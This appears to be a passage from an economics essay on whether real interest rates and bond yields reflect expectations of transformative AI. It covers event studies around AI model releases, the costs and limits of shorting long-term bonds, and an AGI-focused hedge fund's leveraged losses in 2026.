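Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) developed the essay into an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, with better evidence on growth. They compared real interest rates with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years in up to 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. That supports the direction of the argument but implies a σ nearer 0.5 than 1. At 0.5, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% would raise rates by about 15 points instead of 28. Changes in expected growth also explained at most a tenth of the variation in real rates. Chow and colleagues replied that a shock as large as transformative AI would outweigh all other influences on rates.

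The paper also sets out conditions under which the argument fails. One is uncertainty, since people who fear a bad outcome save more as a precaution. In the essay's notation, if v is the variance of growth, the equation becomes:

r = ρ + σg − ½σ²v

Suppose AI raises expected growth by 3 points and the standard deviation of growth from almost nothing to 20 points. If σ is 1, the growth term adds 3 points and the uncertainty term subtracts 2, so the interest rate rises by 1 point. If σ is 2, the growth term adds 6 points and the uncertainty term subtracts 8, so the rate falls by 2 points.

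Expected growth would also fail to raise interest rates if people care only about how much they consume compared with others, because growth that lifts everyone equally would not make an extra dollar less valuable. The same is true if AI keeps creating new goods that people want to buy. Expected extinction would still raise rates in both cases.

Later versions are called *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*. The December 2024 abstract, which climateerinvest (2025) reposted, says that higher growth expectations "do indeed cause" higher real rates. The 2023 draft made the same claim, but its test of causation, based on announcements of new patents, was unfinished.

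### How yields move when companies release AI models

If the theory is right and investors are paying attention, news of faster AI progress should raise long-term yields. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked for this effect in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds, both ordinary and inflation-linked, instead fell around the releases and were still lower six weeks later. At some maturities the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points. Yields began falling 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

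They ran two main tests to check whether this was chance. One replaced the release dates with random dates from the same years, 5,000 times. The other kept the dates but shifted the record of yields backward or forward by up to 199 trading days. They also split the releases using Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. The forecast date for general AI moved closer around 17 releases, which they took as good news about the speed of progress, and further away around the other 13.

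Each p-value in the table is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme, if the test's assumptions hold. Andrews and Farboodi corrected the p-values because they tested many bonds at once.

| Releases | Random dates, 15 days each side | Random dates, 30 days each side | Shifted yields, 15 days each side | Shifted yields, 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
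| 17 with faster progress | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with slower progress | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly strong that yields fall over the shorter window after good-news releases, and weaker that they stay down for six weeks. Over the shorter window, yields also tended to fall more when the Metaculus date moved closer by a larger amount. Dropping any single release, including GPT-4, which came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, changed the results little. But dropping certain sets of two or three made them statistically insignificant.

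*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) points the same way with narrower windows. It adds up the changes in yields over the three days around each of 26 releases, using four estimates of the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. These estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points around the releases, though they rose by about one percentage point over the whole period. Unrelated news has less time to interfere in three days, so the falls are harder to dismiss as an accident of long windows.

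### Why good news about AI might lower yields

Andrews and Farboodi first interpret the falls with a standard model in which a single typical investor sets bond prices. In that model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.47 points of growth or 2.93 points of probability. The abstract of an earlier version contained similar conclusions. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) quoted that abstract under the answer "No".

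These numbers are hard to believe. A fall of 1.47 points would erase most of a growth rate of around 2% a year. The probability figure also conflicts with the 2023 essay, because if investors already thought an extreme outcome very unlikely, its yearly probability could not have fallen by almost 3 points. Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible. In the 2026 version they conclude only that investors "take seriously the possibility" that AI will transform the economy, and leave open what investors expect it to do.

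*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2025) casts doubt on whether the yields were responding to AI progress as such. Andrews and Farboodi's main sample is of closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. Björkegren added open models, which anyone can download and modify, and studied 24 closed and 23 open releases. Fifteen trading days after a closed release, 30-year yields were 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points below trend, while after an open release they were 0.11 to 0.15 points above it. When he pooled the two kinds, the effect was close to zero.

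Metaculus forecasts of when AGI would arrive moved similarly around both kinds of release, so if the bond market had been responding only to the approach of AGI, it should not have moved in opposite directions. Björkegren suggests that open models may lead more companies to borrow and invest, or that investors expect different people to benefit. The release dates may also have coincided with other news. The rise after open releases is less certain than the opposite movement, since some of his tests could not distinguish it from the trend.

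Another explanation is that AI makes government debt safer. Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig point out in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth brings in much more tax but adds little to public spending. By the US Congressional Budget Office's rules of thumb, if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, revenue would fall by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of growth would make US government debt worth $1.3 trillion more. If investors fully priced that in, yields on ordinary government bonds would fall by about 0.7 percentage points. The calculation includes the rise in real interest rates that Chow and colleagues say should come with faster growth, but the improvement in public finances outweighs it.

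This account explains why good news could lower yields without making anyone less hopeful about AI. Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of insurance against a US government default barely moved around most of the releases, which is evidence against the account. That evidence is not decisive, because Kung and Paron expect the effect to come mainly through lower expected inflation and a smaller premium for the risk of holding long-term bonds. The account also does not explain why yields would rise after open releases, even though those should help public finances too.

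Inequality could also explain why interest rates might stay low. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca. In his model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation, the gains go to people who own shares, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds may expect to become poorer as their labor loses value. This challenges Chow and colleagues' reply that the newly rich would determine the interest rate. But the result depends heavily on the model. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), assumed that people's share of AI's output would depend on their wealth when AI arrived. In that model, competition for wealth raised one-year interest rates to between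 10% and 16%.

The yield studies are reasonable evidence that some bond investors respond to AI news, but they are a serious problem for the 2023 argument. If good news about AI lowers yields, a low real rate could mean that investors expect little from AI, or that they expect a lot and the effect on public finances or inequality is holding rates down. The studies do not refute the Ramsey rule for extreme growth, since no release made growth of 30% a year look imminent. They also measure only how yields respond to surprises, so they cannot show whether the level of rates reflects a sensible probability of transformative AI.

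It is too early to judge the 2023 forecast. Its clearest claim, that markets were rejecting transformative AI within ten years, covers the period to the end of 2032, so six of the ten years remain. The bond market has not been wrong so far. AI has advanced fast since the essay appeared, and by the fall of 2023 Metaculus forecasters gave human-level AI a better than 95% chance of arriving before 2040. But the bond market's forecast is about explosive growth or extinction, not what AI systems can do. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

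## Why informed investors might not correct the price of AGI

If the bond market was wrong about transformative AI in 2023, somebody had to bet against it before the price could correct. Chow and colleagues' simplest suggestion was to short LTPZ, a fund that holds long-term inflation-linked US government bonds. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and buys them back later, profiting if the price falls. A three-point rise in yields would cut LTPZ's price by about 45%. (Its duration of 20 implies a 60% fall, but duration overstates large falls.) Chow and colleagues warned that the trade was not arbitrage in the textbook sense, because yields might fall first and leave the trader unable to keep the position open.

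### What the bet costs while the trader waits

Suppose a hedge fund with $100 million of clients' money is convinced that AGI is near and sells short $100 million of these bonds. Yields then fall by one percentage point for reasons unrelated to AI. The bonds gain about 20%, so the fund loses $20 million. If clients react as strongly as in the 1997 example (a = 1.2), they withdraw $4 million, and the loss and withdrawals together reduce the fund's capital by 24%.

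The fund now has $76 million of capital and a $120 million position. To return to one dollar of bonds for each dollar of capital, it has to buy back $44 million of bonds, even though it thinks they are more overpriced than before. If many funds had made the same bet, their buying would push yields down further.

Waiting costs the short seller money even if yields don't move. The short seller owes the lender whatever the bonds pay, which is the real yield plus inflation, and earns interest on the cash from the sale. According to the Federal Reserve's *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2026), 30-year government bonds yielded 5.18% on August 4, 2026, their inflation-linked equivalents yielded 2.96%, and the overnight rate between banks was 3.63%. If inflation equals the gap between the two bond yields, the short seller pays about 5.2% a year and earns about 3.6%, a net cost of about 1.6% a year.

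Short sellers also have to pay a fee to borrow the shares. One trader who looked into shorting LTPZ after the essay appeared found fees of 4 to 6.4% a year. With a 4% fee, the total cost is about 5.6% a year, so yields have to rise by nearly 0.3 points every year for the trader to break even. A three-point rise within three years would still make this an excellent trade, but the same rise over ten years would earn almost nothing. Large funds can avoid the fee by using futures on ordinary government bonds, but then they are also betting on inflation.

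### How the bet has done since 2023

So far, yields have moved in the short seller's favor. The table uses monthly averages from *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), a series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database, and the Federal Reserve's figure for August 4, 2026. The gains are estimates based on a duration of 20, not any fund's actual returns.

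| Date | 30-year real yield | Estimated gain since January 2023, before costs |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 1.42% | – |
| October 2023 | 2.48% | 21% |
| December 2023 | 1.95% | 11% |
| September 2024 | 1.93% | 10% |
| January 2025 | 2.50% | 22% |
| May 2026 | 2.73% | 26% |
| August 4, 2026 | 2.96% | 31% |

Duration overstates large price falls, so the last figure is closer to 26%. A borrowing fee that stayed between 4% and 6.4% would have taken roughly half to three-quarters of that.

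Timing mattered. A manager who made the bet in October 2023 would have lost about 11% by December, and yields did not return to their October level until January 2025. If the manager had made it in February 2010, the yield would have started at 2.16%, fallen to −0.44% by November 2021, and not returned to 2.16% until October 2023, which is longer than most clients would have waited.

Higher government borrowing, tighter monetary policy or a larger premium for the risk of holding long bonds could explain the rise in yields since 2023, even if investors have not come to expect AGI. Yields have also tended to fall around major AI releases. The 2023 model gives a real rate of 2.8% with no chance of transformative AI, so a yield of 2.96% may only reflect the end of a period of unusually low rates.

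Demand for investment could also raise rates. The economist Tyler Cowen predicts that an AI boom would push real rates up because companies would need so much capital. Companies building data centers compete for savings whether or not anyone expects explosive growth or extinction. The short seller profits whichever of these causes raises rates, but only some of them are evidence about when AGI will arrive.

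### Does the theory fit the bond market?

A bet on AGI resolves slowly and is hard for clients to judge, as Shleifer and Vishny's 1997 theory requires. A manager who buys value stocks can point to decades of returns, while nobody has a record of forecasting AGI. In the theory, clients react more strongly to a loss if managers differ widely in skill, and less strongly if the market's errors are volatile.

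Managers probably differ a lot in how well they understand AI, which gives clients a reason to leave quickly after a loss. But real yields often move by a percentage point for reasons unrelated to AI, so a sensible client shouldn't conclude much from one bad year. A manager could offer to cover part of any further losses, but Shleifer and Vishny doubt that managers who have just lost money would be able or willing to do so.

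Firms that trade with their own money have no impatient clients, but they may not make this kind of bet either. A reader of the essay by Chow and colleagues commented that the trading firm Jane Street does not make multi-year bets on interest rates, and that an employee who wanted to make a serious one would have to leave and raise at least hundreds of millions of dollars.

Shleifer and Vishny did expect arbitrage to work well in bonds, but their reasoning applies best to the relative prices of two bonds. Suppose two government bonds each have a duration of 20, and their yields differ by 0.2 points for no good reason. A trader who buys the higher-yielding bond and shorts the other makes about 4% when the gap closes. If all yields fall by a point in the meantime, a 20% gain on one bond cancels a 20% loss on the other. A trader who bets that all long-term yields are too low has no second bond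 to cancel the losses if yields fall further. This trader also can't calculate the right level of yields from other bond prices, because it depends on a forecast for the whole economy.

Limits to arbitrage are more plausible for the level of interest rates than for the gaps between different rates. But existing bondholders could correct the level without short sellers. Many of the private investors who already owned US government bonds could have sold long-term bonds and bought short-term ones without borrowing anything or facing a lender's demand for cash. Some pension funds and insurers need long-term bonds to match their obligations, but many other owners don't. Yields can stay too low only if most of these owners also think transformative AI is unlikely, have never considered it, or see no benefit in acting on it.

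### A payoff that comes too late

Some critics of the 2023 argument think that even investors who are certain AGI is near have no reason to bet on it. For example, a hypothetical machine that paid $100 the day after transformative AI arrived, when its owner would be either dead or too rich to care, would be worth nothing today. Nobody would pay for it on the last day before AI arrived, so nobody would buy it the day before that to resell it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. A bet on higher interest rates has the same problem if rates don't rise until just before AI arrives.

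Chow and colleagues reply that rates could rise well before transformative AI arrives. In their view, someone who refuses the bet on these grounds must expect AI to destroy humanity almost overnight, and must also doubt that markets would notice the danger beforehand. But a trader could refuse the bet with weaker beliefs than these. If the market corrected a month before the end, the trader would still have little time to enjoy the money. The trade is a bet on when other investors will change their minds, and their beliefs could move the wrong way first, as in the 1990 model.

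Their other reply is that someone who expects transformative AI can borrow money and spend it now, whether or not the market ever corrects. If interest rates don't reflect the risk of extinction, such a loan is cheap, because the borrower may never have to repay it. Chow and colleagues suggested that philanthropists with short timelines could borrow to pay for AI safety research.

For ordinary spending, the benefit is modest. Suppose someone has $2 million to spend over 40 years at a real interest rate of zero, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when their spending doubles. With no risk of extinction, their best plan is to spend $50,000 a year. If they come to believe there is a 50% chance that everyone will die in ten years, their best plan is to spend $80,000 a year for ten years and then, if still alive, $40,000 a year. Switching plans is worth about as much to them as an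 extra 5 or 6% of spending every year, but a few thousand people switching would not visibly move interest rates.

The objection is therefore a strong reason to doubt that speculators will correct interest rates, but a weaker reason to doubt that savers will. If speculators cannot profit in time, rates will respond to AGI only once a large share of savers change their plans. Rates would then reflect the beliefs of ordinary savers more than those of the best-informed traders. The objection is much weaker if money keeps its value for some years after AGI arrives.

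### Too few believers, or too little thought

Investors who expect AGI soon may control too little money to correct the price. A fund with $10 billion that shorted $10 billion of bonds with a duration of 20 would offset only 0.3% of the interest-rate risk in the $17 trillion of privately held US government bonds. Investors who disagreed would willingly take the other side of the trade.

However, a price can move without much trading. When a central bank makes a surprise announcement, bond dealers change their quotes at once. But this works only if other investors accept what the news implies. The arguments for short AI timelines have been public for years, so a fund that bets on them reveals its opinion but no new facts. The objection explains how a correct minority could fail to move the price, but it assumes that the minority is correct, and a mistaken minority would fail to move it in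 the same way.

Most bond traders may never have put a probability on transformative AI. A commenter on the 2023 essay argued that prices only combine what traders think, so they cannot include a forecast that traders have not made. Other commenters replied that people have a large incentive to look for important probabilities that everyone else is ignoring, and that investors can hardly have missed such a highly publicized industry.

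They also argued about whether the stock market had been slow to react to Covid-19. American shares began to fall on February 20, 2020. That was weeks after some of these readers had started preparing for a pandemic, but one day before the first day on which at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases. Any delay lasted only weeks, so the episode is a poor guide to how markets treat a possibility that is decades away.

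Inattention was a better explanation in 2023 than it is now. Yields have moved around the time of AI releases, which suggests that some bond investors follow the subject. But they may be thinking about productivity, government debt or company borrowing rather than growth of 30% a year. A trader can know a lot about AI without having considered what a 30-year bond should yield if AGI arrives in ten years.

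### When money keeps its value

Another objection is that low interest rates could be the right price even if everyone expects AGI. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) quotes the economics writer Nicholas Decker, who points out that growth brings new and better goods as well as more of the old ones. If AI creates things that people badly want and cannot buy today, such as treatments that add decades to their lives, an extra dollar could be worth more after AGI than before it. People would then save more, and AGI "could be heralded by falling interest rates".

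In the past, new goods seem to have slowed the fall in the value of extra money as people got richer, without reversing it. Under the equation behind the 2023 argument, if new goods reduced σ from 1 to 0.2, growth of 30% a year would still imply a real interest rate of about 7%, assuming the same 1% discount rate as before. σ would have to drop below 0.06 for the rate to fall below the 2.8% that the 2023 model gives without transformative AI. Doubling a person's income would then reduce the value of an extra dollar by only about 4%. Life extension might keep the value of money that high for some people, depending on its price. Decker's objection therefore makes low rates weaker evidence against safe AGI, but they are still evidence, and the objection does not apply to extinction.

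### Betting on AI companies instead

Investors who expect AGI soon have mostly bet on AI shares, which offer higher possible returns than bonds. The best known is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Chow and colleagues thanked for conversations about their essay. In 2024 he published a long essay predicting rapid progress in AI and started a hedge fund, Situational Awareness, to invest on that basis. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) put the fund's size at $1.5 billion in October 2025. According to The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*, the fund reported a return of 439% for the first half of 2026.

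Estimates of the fund's peak size differ. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) gives $45 billion, while Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reports only that the fund managed more than $20 billion before the summer. The fund lost 67% in July 2026 and had about $10 billion left, which implies roughly $30 billion at the start of the month if clients added and withdrew nothing. Even the lowest estimate of the peak is more than ten times the fund's size nine months earlier. Much of that growth came from high returns, but the fund also attracted outside money. A shortage of capital can therefore ease quickly once an investor who believes in AGI has a good record.

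The same fund also shows how quickly capital can disappear. Roytburg reports that the fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. With three borrowed dollars, it would hold four dollars of shares for each dollar of its own, so a 25% fall would wipe it out. In late July, the shares of some memory-chip makers fell by 30%. Rival traders worked out what the fund owned and sold those shares short, expecting that it would have to sell. Banks demanded more collateral, and the fund sold shares to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. Citadel, a much larger investment firm, then bought most of the fund's listed shares at more than 10% below their market value. According to The Decoder, some of those shares soon recovered.

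This is close to the 1997 model, in which a fund's resources include what it can borrow, although here the lenders forced the sales before clients could withdraw. The model leaves out the danger that rivals will trade against a weakened fund. The recovery suggests that the forced sales had pushed some prices too low, but it doesn't show that AI shares were underpriced before the fall. Investors had begun to doubt that spending on AI infrastructure would pay off, and they may have been right. Even after this episode, the fund was up 80% for the year, and by November Aschenbrenner was discussing borrowing again and raising new money.

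The fund also suggests why bonds could stay mispriced even if believers had plenty of money. If yields rose three percentage points, a short seller using no borrowed money would earn about 45% before costs, possibly over many years. Someone confident about AI could reasonably expect higher returns from chip makers and data centers, and would put scarce capital there first.

### Wrong in which direction?

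The main weakness of this argument is that limits to arbitrage show only that a price can be wrong, not whether it is or in which direction. An investor who thinks the market overestimates the chance of AGI, and that long-term yields are therefore too high, faces the same obstacles. That investor would buy long-term bonds and risk losses and impatient clients if yields rose. Such bonds bought in January 2023 had lost about a quarter of their price by August 2026, before counting interest and inflation adjustments.

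Other forces can also push yields either way. Heavy bond buying by pension funds, as in Britain in the 2000s, could hold yields down and hide a growing expectation of AGI. Heavy government borrowing could raise yields, and the rise could be mistaken for such an expectation. A critic who thinks yields were too low in 2023 therefore needs evidence about AI itself, because the theory of arbitrage cannot show that AGI was more likely than investors believed.
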